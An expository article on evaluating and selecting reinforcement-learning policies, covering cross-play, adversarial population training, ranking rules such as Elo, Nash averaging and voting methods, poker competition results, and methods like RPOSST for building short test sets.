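A policy can also fail with partners that share its goal. In Jha and colleagues' grid game, each pair of red and blue agents trained by self-play settles on which agent goes up and which goes down. Suppose red goes up in six of ten training runs and down in the other four. All ten pairs score perfectly in training. If developers then match each red agent with the blue agents from the other nine runs, a red agent that goes up succeeds with five of them and one that goes down succeeds with three.

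Cross-play means testing agents with partners from other training runs. It reveals a dependence on private conventions that the training score does not show, but it can still favour the wrong candidate. If the system's users all expect red to go down, the six agents with the better cross-play scores will fail.

The drop in score can be very large in games with many possible conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Agents that train together may learn to treat a hint about one card as a coded instruction about another. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that one kind of self-play agent scored about 24 out of 25 with its training partner but only about 2.5 in cross-play, where it was paired with agents from other training runs. The paper's remedy was to shuffle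 interchangeable features of the game, such as the card colours, separately for each partner during training, so that a code based on a particular colour would not work. The best version of this method scored about 22 in cross-play.

An agent trained with other agents can do poorly with people, who have different habits. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simplified, two-player version of the cooking game Overcooked. When paired with a model of human play, agents trained with one another did much worse than agents trained with such a model. The same gap appeared with real human partners, but it was smaller. The paper explains that a perfect player in a two-player contest can only gain from its opponent's mistakes, but a cooperative agent that relies on a perfect partner can fail completely when the partner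 makes one.

Jha and colleagues found that training on varied maps can make agents better at working with new partners, but Zhang and colleagues' foraging agents also needed to train with varied partners.

Driving is neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive. Even a perfect driver can't avoid every driver who is trying to hit them, so a crash with a hostile driver doesn't necessarily mean a policy is flawed. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier research that limited the attacking cars to causing collisions the policy could have prevented. Driving policies trained by imitation were still vulnerable.

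### Training against a population

If self-play fails because its opponents are too alike, training against a varied population should help. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an opponent controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. With several opponents, one can exploit too much lean to the north by blowing from the south, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

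In experiments on three simulated robots, each opponent could add a limited disturbance to the robot's actions and earned whatever reward the robot lost. The robots trained against a population of one or more opponents, with one chosen at random for each episode. Robots trained with a single opponent did well against it but very badly against opponents from other training runs. Robots trained with three did well against both their own opponents and those from other runs.

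The researchers also changed the friction of individual body parts, a kind of change that the opponents had not been able to produce. These are the average rewards over ten seeds:

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One opponent | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three opponents | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five opponents | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
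| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of opponents instead of a single one helped the one-legged Hopper a lot, the two-legged Half-Cheetah less, and the four-legged Ant hardly at all. Varying friction and mass at random worked best for Hopper and Ant but badly for Half-Cheetah, because the policy concentrated on the slipperiest surfaces at the expense of the rest. With a better-chosen range of friction, random variation gave the most robust Half-Cheetah too, but training against a population had the advantage that nobody had to choose such a range.

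Results on Hopper improved with up to three opponents and then generally declined, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed, so each opponent got less of it. Vinitsky and colleagues also don't have a firm explanation for why training against a population of opponents helps.

Selection was also a problem in their experiments. When a policy trains against an opponent that is also learning, a high reward may mean that the policy is strong or that the opponent is weak, and a low reward is just as ambiguous. The researchers therefore chose their hyperparameters by performance on separate validation tasks. Weak opponents can also harm training. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, warns that an attacker rewarded only for the robot's losses may stop improving, and that the robot then overfits to it. The paper proposes also rewarding the attacker for causing safety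 failures.

Czempin and Gleave trained agents against populations of opponents, then tested them against new attackers in two simple games. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to beat self-play victims that had trained for 25 million. They needed almost twice as long to beat victims that had trained against a population of 80 opponents. But each of those opponents trained for as long as the main agent, so this defence took 81 times as many training steps.

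Population training delayed the first successful attack, but attackers that kept training eventually beat the agents it produced. The self-play agents held up better against these attackers, whose results against them got worse on average after about 20 million steps.

In the other game, Simple Push, two training opponents gave as much protection as 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. The number of opponents a defence needs may therefore depend more on how many distinct strategies the game offers than on how complicated it looks. This is hard to know in advance. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen and How, 2019) proposes measuring robustness during training instead. The method trains a separate opponent against the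 current policy, treats that opponent's success as a noisy measure of the policy's weakness, and uses it to adjust the training population.

The self-play agents in Laser Tag also ranged from very robust to easy to beat, while population training made the agents more uniform. With the training steps that one agent needs against 80 opponents, a developer could train about 40 self-play agents and attack each for as many steps as it was trained. Czempin and Gleave did not compare these two ways of using the steps, but where self-play agents differ this much, choosing the most robust one might achieve some of what a large training population does.

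## Turning results on many conditions into one ranking

Testing candidates in new environments and against new attackers gives each several scores. Unless one candidate is best on every test, developers need a rule for combining these scores, and the choice of rule can determine which policy they deploy.

### A delivery robot on four surfaces

Suppose a company has three policies for a delivery robot. It trained them all on dry pavement, then tested them there and on three other surfaces. This result matrix, with invented numbers, gives the share of deliveries that each policy completed:

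| Policy | Dry pavement (training) | Wet pavement | Gravel | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Each policy is the best choice under at least one reasonable rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | A |
| Average of all four surfaces | 0.638 | 0.675 | 0.725 | C |
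| Average of the worst two | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.60 | B |
| Worst surface | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |

The average also depends on how many tests of each kind the company runs. Near-copies of the training condition are the easiest tests to build. If the company tests on five identical stretches of dry pavement and averages all eight results, A scores 0.794 and C scores 0.788, so A now ranks first even though the company has learned nothing new about any of the policies.

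### What each rule assumes about deployment

A weighted average equals the expected success rate in deployment if each weight is the share of deliveries on that surface. Equal weights therefore assume that snow will be as common as dry pavement. A company that doesn't know the shares can calculate how much they would have to change to alter its choice. A is best only if more than 60% of deliveries are on dry pavement, and B only if more than 40% are on snow, assuming in each case that the other three surfaces are equally common.

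Developers can also give hard conditions more weight without ignoring the easy ones. Morrill and colleagues weighted each test case in proportion to exp(−βm), where m is the average result on that test case across policies and β sets how much difficulty counts. They used β values of 0, 1, 2 and 4. In the robot example, C wins when β is 0 or 1, and B wins narrowly at 2 (0.656 to 0.654) and clearly at 4 (0.637 to 0.576). These weights depend on which policies are in the pool, so adding more that fail in snow would make snow count for more.

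Choosing by the minimum assumes that each policy will meet only its own worst condition. This makes sense when an opponent can bring about that condition, as KataGo's attackers did. But the weather doesn't depend on which robot the company deploys. In a city that seldom has snow, B would do 10 to 15 percentage points worse than C on the other three surfaces and better only on the few days a year when it snows.

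The minimum is also sensitive to noise, because it uses only one entry per policy. With 25 test deliveries per surface, B's lowest measured rate would average about 0.56, although its true minimum is 0.60. B's four rates are close together, so any of them can come out lowest by chance. C's rate in snow is so far below its others that its measured minimum would still average about 0.40, so the error mainly lowers the score of B, the more consistent policy.

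Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst, so it lies between the minimum and the overall average. With four equally weighted surfaces, CVaR at 25% is the minimum, CVaR at 50% is the average of the worst two, and CVaR at 100% is the average of all four. B ranks first at fractions up to about 58%, and C ranks first above that.

CVaR at 50% is also the lowest average that reweighting the surfaces can produce if no weight more than doubles. It therefore suits a company that has estimated how common each surface will be but thinks any of them could be up to twice as common.

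Developers using CVaR must also decide what counts as an outcome. The calculation above uses the average result on each surface. If the company instead counted each delivery as a success or a failure and took the worst half of all deliveries, C would rank first, because that half would contain all of a policy's failures and C has the fewest overall.

### Elo ratings and cycles

When the test cases are opponents, developers often rank policies by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. Each player has a single number R, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them:

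expected score of i against j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Elo scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K scales the change.

Like any single rating, Elo can't represent the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors. If they all play each other equally often, they get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between rock and paper, even though paper always wins.

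The ratings also depend on which other players are in the pool. Suppose a second scissors player joins, every pair plays equally often, and the ratings are those that best fit all the results. Rock now beats two opponents, and its rating is 92 points above the scissors players' and 183 points above paper's. Elo therefore predicts that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, although rock still loses every game against paper. A pool of saved checkpoints can easily produce this distortion, because many of them may play almost identically.

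Multidimensional Elo gives each player extra numbers that can represent cycles. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), someone can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of an agent.

### Nash averaging and the single hard test

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, a rating method whose results don't change when copies of an agent or task are added. It treats the result matrix as a game. When agents are tested on tasks, one player chooses an agent to maximize the score, and the other chooses a task to minimize it. Each player can choose at random, with a set probability for each option. The method finds an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. An agent's rating is its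 average score across tasks, weighted by the tasks' equilibrium probabilities.

For contests between agents, both players choose agents, and the equilibrium is the kind of Nash distribution from which DeepMind drew its AlphaStar agents. In rock-paper-scissors, every agent has a rating of zero. If a second scissors agent joins, the two split the one-third probability of scissors, and all the ratings stay at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can include every available task and agent without harm, apart from the extra computation.

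The delivery robot shows a problem with this conclusion. Snow gives the lowest score for all three policies, so the player who chooses surfaces always chooses snow. The other player's best reply is B, which scores highest in snow. Neither player can then gain by switching, so the game settles on B and snow. Each policy's rating is therefore its score in snow, which is 0.60 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for A. A would still come last even if it completed every delivery on the other three surfaces.

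Adding four more stretches of dry pavement changes nothing, as the method guarantees. But if the company adds a test that no policy can pass, such as a locked gate, all the equilibrium weight goes to the gate and all three policies tie at zero. The method handles redundant and easy tests well, but someone still has to check the hard ones. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* similarly argues that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available.

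Nash averaging can also give a lower rating to the policy with the best worst case. Suppose policy X completes 90% of deliveries on gravel and 30% in snow, policy Y does the reverse, and policy Z completes 55% on both. The equilibrium gives each surface a probability of one half, so X and Y are rated 0.60 and Z is rated 0.55. A developer who can choose between X and Y at random, with equal odds, for each delivery will average 60% on either surface. One who has to deploy a single policy might prefer Z, because X and Y each complete only 30% of deliveries on one surface.

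The immunity to copies applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A later method, payoff ratings, works for games with more players and partly shared interests but doesn't guarantee this immunity. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) introduces a rating that preserves the immunity in these games. An agent's rating depends on how much a player would gain by switching to that agent from an equilibrium. The paper also discusses the problem of copies in tests of language models, where prompts often measure overlapping skills. A model's score on a thousand prompts may depend largely on one skill that hundreds of them share.

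### Alpha-Rank and the problem of units

Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced another method, alpha-Rank, in 2019. It models a population whose members all use the same policy until one of them tries another. The new policy is more likely to spread to the whole population if it scores higher, and a parameter α sets how strongly scores affect this. Alpha-Rank orders the policies by the share of time the population spends on each over many repetitions of this process. In rock-paper-scissors, the population keeps cycling, so each policy gets a third of the time.

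In 2020, Jordan and colleagues proposed applying alpha-Rank to a game between agents and tasks. In the robot example, one population consists of policies and the other of surfaces, and a surface spreads when it makes the robot fail. Snow soon replaces the other surfaces, and B replaces the other policies. With a large α, the process spends nearly all of its time at that pair, so alpha-Rank ranks B first, as Nash averaging does.

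Both methods compare scores across tasks, so the scores need a common scale. Suppose we report the same snow results as points out of ten, giving A 2, B 6 and C 4, but leave the other tests as shares between 0 and 1. Gravel now has the lowest number for every policy, and Nash averaging ranks C first instead of B. The ordinary average now ranks B first instead of C, because the snow scores dominate it.

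Putting scores on a common scale also requires judging how much a difference matters on each test. Ten percentage points of success on an easy delivery may matter less than ten points on a hard one, and dividing each test's scores by its maximum doesn't account for that.

### Voting methods

Voting methods avoid the problem of units because they use only the order of the policies on each test. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applies them by treating every task as a voter that ranks the agents. In the robot example, the votes are:

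| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Dry pavement | A, C, B |
| Wet pavement | C, A, B |
| Gravel | C, B, A |
| Snow | B, C, A |

C beats both A and B by three votes to one, so it wins under any method that picks a candidate that beats each of the others. A and B tie at two votes each. The votes don't reflect the size of a difference, so C's success rate in snow could fall from 0.40 to 0.21 without changing any of them. That is a drawback when the scores are comparable, because a company would want to know about such a fall.

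Adding near-copies of a candidate can also change the winner under some voting methods. The Borda count gives a policy one point for each rival ranked below it on each test. C wins the original vote with six points, against three each for A and B. If the company adds four checkpoints that are slightly worse than B on every surface but otherwise the same, B gains four points on each of the four tests. C gains four points on three tests but none on the snow test, where the copies rank above it. B now wins by 19 points to 18.

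Ranked Pairs avoids this. It accepts pairwise results in order from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. C still beats B and each of the copies by three votes to one, so it stays first.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that this guarantee for Ranked Pairs comes from ordinary elections, and tests clones in a setting where the ranking is updated as results come in. The experiment adds eight clones to eight agents. A coin toss determines whether a clone goes directly ahead of or behind its original in the task rankings. The experiment measures errors only in the ranking of the original eight, so a method can't gain or lose from how it orders the clones.

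Ranked Pairs protects against copied candidates but not against copied tests. If the company has five stretches of dry pavement, five of the eight voters rank A first, so A wins under Ranked Pairs too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that letting repeated tasks count is useful because evaluators can give a task more weight by repeating it. Nash averaging doesn't allow this, because extra copies have no effect.

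### Two winners at a poker competition

*Computer poker* (Rubin and Watson, 2011) describes two rules that the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, has used to choose a winner. The bankroll rule picks the program with the largest total winnings. The instant run-off rule removes the program that did worst against the current pool, recalculates the results without it, and repeats until one program is left. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair of programs plays the same set of hands twice, with the cards swapped and the programs' memories of the first round erased before the second.

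In 2008 the two rules would have put the top three programs in opposite orders in the two-player no-limit event, in which players may bet all their chips. Each pair played 100,000 hands. The table, from *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008), gives each program's average winnings in small bets per hand:

| Program | Against Tartanian2 | Against BluffBot | Against Hyperborean08 | Against Ballarat | Average |
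|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | – | −0.611 | −0.625 | 5.371 | 1.378 |
| BluffBot | 0.611 | – | −0.109 | 2.566 | 1.023 |
| Hyperborean08 | 0.625 | 0.109 | – | 2.130 | 0.954 |
| Ballarat | −5.371 | −2.566 | −2.130 | – | −3.355 |

Tartanian2 had the highest average only because it won so much from Ballarat, the weakest program; it lost to both of the others. The organisers used the instant run-off, which eliminated Ballarat first. Among the remaining three, Hyperborean08 averaged 0.367, BluffBot 0.251 and Tartanian2 −0.618. This eliminated Tartanian2, and Hyperborean08 then won the event by beating BluffBot.

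Which program would earn the most against a different set of opponents depends on the share of weak ones. Suppose some of a program's opponents are like Ballarat and the rest are an even mix of its two stronger rivals. Hyperborean08 earns the most if opponents like Ballarat make up less than about 21% of the total, BluffBot if they make up between about 21% and 24%, and Tartanian2 if they make up more. In the competition itself, Ballarat was a third of the opponents each other program faced. Nash averaging would agree with the run-off here. Hyperborean08 beat every other program, so the equilibrium consists of Hyperborean08 alone, and each program's rating is its result against Hyperborean08.

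The two-player limit event that year, with fixed bet sizes, had two official winners. GS4-Beta won on total winnings, averaging 0.201 small bets per hand. It lost four of its eight matches, each by at most 0.036 small bets per hand, but won about 0.7 per hand from each of the two weakest entrants. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium averaged 0.181 but won all eight of its matches and came first under the other rule, which used wins and losses with a run-off.

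A weakness of counting only wins is that a tiny margin counts as much as a large one. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium beat its sister program, Hyperborean08-Online, by 0.002 small bets per hand, with a margin of error of 0.014. If luck had reversed that result, both programs would have had seven wins and one loss.

Ranking by total winnings and ranking by run-off again produced different winners in 2010 and 2012. In the 2010 two-player limit event, PULPO won on total winnings and Rockhopper won the run-off (Computer Poker Research Group, 2010). Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found that neither was the least exploitable of the entrants they examined. A perfect opponent could win 399 thousandths of a big blind per game from PULPO and 300 from Rockhopper, but only 135 from the Hyperborean version that finished third in the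 run-off. At the 2012 no-limit event, Hyperborean won the run-off without losing a match, while Little.Rock had the highest total because it took many chips from weaker programs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*.

The program Intermission won under both rules in 2017, but PokerBot5, which finished fifth in the run-off, nearly beat it on the total. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, reported that Intermission won an average of 329.69 thousandths of a big blind per hand and PokerBot5 won 327.11. The organisers had only about 65% confidence in that order. In the run-off, PokerBot5 lost an average of 209 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the programs ranked above it.

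The competition also provides a real example of duplicated tests. In February 2016, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016) reported that Baby Tartanian8 had won the no-limit event on total winnings and come third in the run-off. The organisers had run extra matches to separate the top four programs, but a mistake with the random seeds meant that all of those matches used the same sequence of cards. *ACPC 2016* (Waugh, 2016) estimated that this left an effective sample of two between the top programs. After new matches, Baby Tartanian8 won the run-off as well.

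Nash averaging would not have caught this mistake. It ignores repeated rows or columns of the result matrix, but here the repeated matches were inside single entries, which looked like averages over many independent matches.

### When a simple average is enough

If developers know how often each condition will occur and the score measures what they care about, they want to maximise the average score weighted by those frequencies. Suppose 50% of the robot's deliveries will be on dry pavement, 30% on wet pavement, 15% on gravel and 5% in snow. C will complete 82.0% of them, A 81.5% and B 71.3%. Choosing B, which ranks first under both Nash averaging and the minimum score, would lead to about 11 more failures per hundred deliveries than choosing C.

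Duplicated tests also cause little trouble when the frequencies are known. The company can assign 50% to dry pavement as a group and divide it evenly among the dry stretches it has tested, so five stretches would get 10% each. This requires someone to recognise which tests belong together, and immunity to copies is most useful when a large collection of tests makes that hard.

It is more reasonable to assume known frequencies for weather than for opponents. The company can estimate from past records how often it snows, and its choice of policy won't change that. But opponents that exploit a game-playing policy may become more common after its release. An average weighted by how often each opponent appeared last year would then overestimate how well the policy will do, which strengthens the case for a rule that gives more weight to bad results.

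Some failures may also cost more than others. For example, a person might have to collect a robot stuck in snow. The company can still use an average as the score, multiplying the cost of each kind of failure by how often it will happen. With the shares above, B becomes the best choice once a failure in snow costs about 12 times as much as a failure on any other surface.

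## Choosing a few test cases that stand in for many

Each of these ranking rules needs a full result matrix. With 46 opponents and 20 races against each, testing one new racing policy takes 920 races. Developers can avoid most of these races if results against a few opponents predict the result against all 46.

Exam boards face a similar problem when they choose a short exam from a large bank of questions, a task called test construction in educational testing. Morrill and colleagues adapted the idea to trained policies in RPOSST, short for "robust population optimization for a small set of test cases". Developers first run a limited number of policies on every test case. RPOSST then looks for a few cases on which each policy's weighted average score is close to its score on the full set, and developers run later candidates only on those cases.

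### Replacing five opponents with two

Morrill and colleagues illustrate the idea with five policies that serve as both candidates and opponents. Each policy beats all the lower-numbered ones. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a match against itself as 0. A policy's full score is its average over all five opponents, which gives −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for policies 1 to 5.

| Opponents in the short test | Scores of policies 1 to 5 | Largest error |
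|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 4, equal weights | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3 and 5, weighted 4:7:4 | −0.73, −0.47, 0, 0.47, 0.73 | 0.07 |

The strongest opponent makes a poor test on its own. Policy 4 loses to it and scores −1, although the policy's full score is 0.4. Two opponents from nearer the middle reduce the largest error to 0.2, and three reduce it to 0.07.

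However, a more accurate test doesn't always lead to a better choice. The test against opponent 5 has the largest errors but correctly ranks policy 5 first, while the more accurate test against opponent 3 leaves policies 4 and 5 tied. RPOSST minimises errors in the scores, so it can select a test that is worse at identifying the best candidate.

### How RPOSST finds a short test

The policies that developers run on every test case are the tuning policies, and their results fill the matrix A. Developers also decide how many cases, m, the short test may contain, and list the weightings of the full test that they may later care about, such as one that stresses off-track driving. For a policy π and a full-test weighting w, the short test's error is

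error(π, w) = |Σ vᵢA(i, π) − Σ wᵢA(i, π)|

where vᵢ is the weight of case i in the short test, and is zero for the cases left out.

RPOSST treats the search as a game between two parts of the program, a test designer and an adversary. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer proposes m test cases and their weights.
2. The program draws N pairs at random, each made up of a tuning policy and a full-test weighting. The developers set the probability of each pair.
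3. The adversary picks the k pairs for which the short test has the largest errors.
4. The designer's loss is the average error over those k pairs, and it adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

Averaging over the worst k of N draws is called k-of-N robustness, a measure from Chen and Bowling's *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. If k equals N, the loss is the ordinary average error, which makes sense if future candidates will be just like the tuning policies. With k = 1 and N = 100, it is close to the largest error. As N grows without limit and k/N stays fixed at η, the loss approaches the CVaR of the errors, which is the average error over the worst fraction η of all pairs. The program can compute this average exactly from a finite list of pairs, without random draws.

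Morrill and colleagues set η to 1%, which comes close to using only the worst case. Their main Gran Turismo experiment paired about 37 tuning policies with four weightings, for about 148 pairs, so the worst 1% consisted of the worst pair and about half the weight of the next. Their poker experiments had at most 60 pairs, so the worst 1% was always a single pair.

The designer adjusts its weights with an algorithm called regret matching⁺. For each case in the short test, it keeps a running total qᵢ of how much better the previous rounds would have gone with all the weight on that case. After each round it updates

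qᵢ ← max(0, qᵢ + gᵢ − ḡ)

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss falls as case i gets more weight, and ḡ is the average of these rates under the current weights. The next weights are proportional to the totals.

Suppose the designer starts with equal weights on opponents 1, 3 and 5 from the poster example. The largest error is 0.13, shared by policies 1 and 5. Say the adversary picks policy 5, whose short score of 0.67 is below its full score of 0.8. Policy 5 beats opponents 1 and 3 but only draws with itself, so the update overcorrects by moving all the weight to opponents 1 and 3. Policy 4 now scores 1 instead of 0.4, and the next update puts three quarters of the weight on opponent 5. The swings shrink as the totals grow, but a later round can still be worse than an earlier one, so the exact version of RPOSST keeps the best test from all the rounds.

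The program does this for every set of m cases. With 46 opponents, there are 1,035 pairs, 15,180 sets of three and about 1.4 million sets of five. For larger tests, the program can add cases in stages, though this may reduce accuracy.

For the exact version, Morrill and colleagues prove that after T rounds

L(chosen test) ≤ L(best test of m cases) + 2G√(m/T)

where L is the average error over the worst fraction η of pairs and G is the steepest rate at which the error can change with a weight. If results lie between 0 and 1, G is at most 1. After 500 rounds with two cases, the last term is therefore at most 0.13, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

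The version with random draws has a weaker guarantee. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − α), its test is within ε/q of the best one. ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and α falls exponentially as the program takes more samples to compare the finished tests. A smaller p or q makes the guarantee more likely to hold but loosens the bound.

Neither result guarantees that a good short test exists. If no two cases represent the full set, RPOSST will return a poor pair. The exact version computes the chosen test's loss on the tuning policies, so developers can check that loss and allow more cases if it is too high.

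### A passing game, poker and Gran Turismo

Morrill and colleagues tried RPOSST on three kinds of game. In each, they collected results for every pairing of policies, hid between 20% and 60% of the policies from the algorithm, and built tests made up of one, two or three opponents. They then measured the errors in the hidden policies' scores, repeating the process for 100 random choices of hidden policies.

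The experiments compared RPOSST with simpler methods. "Minimax uniform" gives the chosen opponents equal weights and picks the set with the smallest maximum error, which is what RPOSST does if it stops before the first round. "Iterative minimax" adds one opponent at a time, like the greedy methods used in educational testing. "Miniaverage uniform" also gives equal weights but minimises the average error.

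The researchers invented Racing Arrows, a toy game that imitates overtaking. A leader and a faster follower each secretly choose an angle. The leader wins if the two arrows are close enough for it to block the follower. Otherwise, whoever travels farther wins. With 50 policies in each role, RPOSST and minimax uniform did about equally well and clearly beat the other methods on the policies that were hardest to score. Adjusting the weights did not help here because equal weights on the right two opponents already worked well. In a larger version with 500 policies in each role, the methods could use only 20 of them to build a test for the rest, and RPOSST was almost always among the best.

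The poker data came from two events of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. RPOSST had a substantial advantage on the 15 programs from the 2017 no-limit event, where unequal weights helped. On the 12 programs from the 2012 limit event, it was one of several methods with similarly low errors.

For Gran Turismo 7, the pool contained 43 checkpoints from one training run and three drivers built into the game. Each pair raced one on one 20 times. When the score was the win rate, RPOSST had noticeably lower errors than the other methods on the four hardest combinations of hidden policy and weighting. In a second version, where both cars scored −1 if they collided, all the methods had similar and larger errors.

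RPOSST chose the same two opponents, numbers 16 and 41, in 90 of the 100 repetitions. Policies 1, 29 and 43 came out strongest against these two, as they did against the full set of 46 opponents. (Policy 1 is a built-in driver with an overpowered car, and the other two are trained.) This agreement is encouraging, but it is not a test on unseen candidates, because each of the three was among the tuning policies in most repetitions. The experiments with hidden policies measured errors in scores, not how often the short test picked the best policy.

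Choosing the same pair repeatedly makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't prove that the pair is the best. Iterative minimax was almost as consistent with a different pair, opponents 32 and 39, which it chose in 87 repetitions. Miniaverage uniform chose its most frequent pair only five times.

Across the games, the methods that guarded against large errors usually beat miniaverage uniform. Preparing for different policies also mattered more than preparing for different weightings. A developer with a few dozen test cases could therefore start with minimax uniform, which needs only a search through all the pairs, and switch to RPOSST if unequal weights reduce the error.

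### Why a strong and a weak opponent complement each other

Educational testing offers a way to understand the choice of opponents 16 and 41. The Rasch model, which *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) applies to a language model agent, gives each candidate an ability θ and each test case a difficulty β. The probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

and the information that one result gives about the candidate's ability is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. Against an opponent of difficulty 0, a weak candidate with an ability of −3 wins about 5% of the time, and each race yields only 0.045. An opponent of difficulty −3 would yield 0.25, more than five times as much.

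Opponent 41 wins about half its races against the pool, so it divides the candidates roughly into a stronger and a weaker half. Opponent 16 is weaker and separates the worst policies from the rest.

In the Rasch model, a weak opponent would give little information about the strongest candidates, since they should all beat it. But racing policies have different styles, and a policy whose style works well against opponent 41 could still lose to opponent 16. The best policies in the pool almost always beat 16, so a clean record against it supports a good but noisier result against 41. RPOSST can use such patterns because it works directly from the result matrix and doesn't assume that a single number describes each policy's ability.

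### When new candidates differ from the tuning policies

The guarantee applies to the tuning policies and to new candidates that mix them, such as one that picks policy 4 or policy 5 at random before each match. The mixture's results are averages of the two policies' results, so the short test's error for the mixture can't exceed the larger of its errors for the two.

A new kind of policy has no such protection. Suppose a sixth policy in the poster example beats opponents 1, 3 and 5 but loses to 2 and 4. It scores 0.2 on the full test but a perfect 1 on the three-opponent test, so it would be chosen over policy 5, which scores 0.8 on the full test and 0.73 on the three-opponent test.

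Morrill and colleagues recommend using varied tuning policies, produced in a similar way to the future candidates. Their Gran Turismo experiments were an easy case, because almost all the policies came from one training run and most of the hidden checkpoints had close neighbours among the tuning policies.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested several ways of shortening eight benchmarks on a more varied set of candidates, language model agents. When Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, the short tests' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full rankings, and their predictions of the full scores had an average R² of 0.74. Ndzomga then left out every agent that used a particular scaffold, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. The rank correlation fell only to 0.87, but R² fell to 0.50. R² was even lower, at 0.46, when the left-out agents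 were a random fifth of the total, so unfamiliar scaffolds can't fully explain the weaker predictions.

A greedy algorithm that chose tasks to fit earlier agents' scores also did worse than a simple rule that kept the tasks 30% to 70% of those agents had passed. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for the algorithm and 0.91 for the rule, and Ndzomga attributes the difference to overfitting. RPOSST also searches many combinations of test cases for the best fit to a limited number of policies, so developers should check the test it selects on policies they kept out of the search.

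*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) proposes tailoring the test to each language model. Each new model first answers a small common set of questions. The method then finds the earlier models that gave the most similar answers and uses their results to choose the remaining questions.

Even a short test that exactly reproduced the score on the listed cases would miss the ring attack on KataGo if no listed opponent used it. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the matrix itself. For a policy that wins half its races, the win rate over 40 races has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 over 920 races. It is therefore better to use some of the saved races to repeat the chosen match-ups.

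Building the matrix takes 1,702 match-ups, since each of the 37 tuning policies plays all 46 opponents. Testing each later candidate on only the selected opponents saves 44 match-ups. If the tuning policies are not themselves candidates, the developers need to test 39 later candidates before the savings exceed the match-ups used to build the matrix.

### Choosing each test case from the results so far

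RPOSST gives every candidate the same test, whereas an adaptive test chooses each case based on the candidate's earlier results, like a computerised exam that gives harder questions after correct answers. The procedure in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* first estimates the difficulty of every question from past runs. It starts a new agent with an ability estimate of zero, then repeatedly runs the question with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's estimated chance of passing, and updates the ability estimate. This selects the question whose p is closest to one half.

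*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) tested this approach with coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The table shows how strongly ability estimates from a short test correlated with estimates from all 500 tasks.

| Tasks run | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When agents were tested on 25 random tasks, the share they solved differed from their true success rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Adjusting the same results for the known difficulty of the tasks reduced the error to 4.8 points, and choosing the tasks adaptively reduced it to 3.2. More than half of the improvement came from knowing how hard the tasks were, which requires results from many earlier agents.

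*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method for testing physical robots that builds a statistical model of how a policy's performance varies with features of the task, and uses the model to choose the next trial. The paper reports that this method needed at least 20% to 40% fewer trials than random testing to describe a policy's performance accurately.

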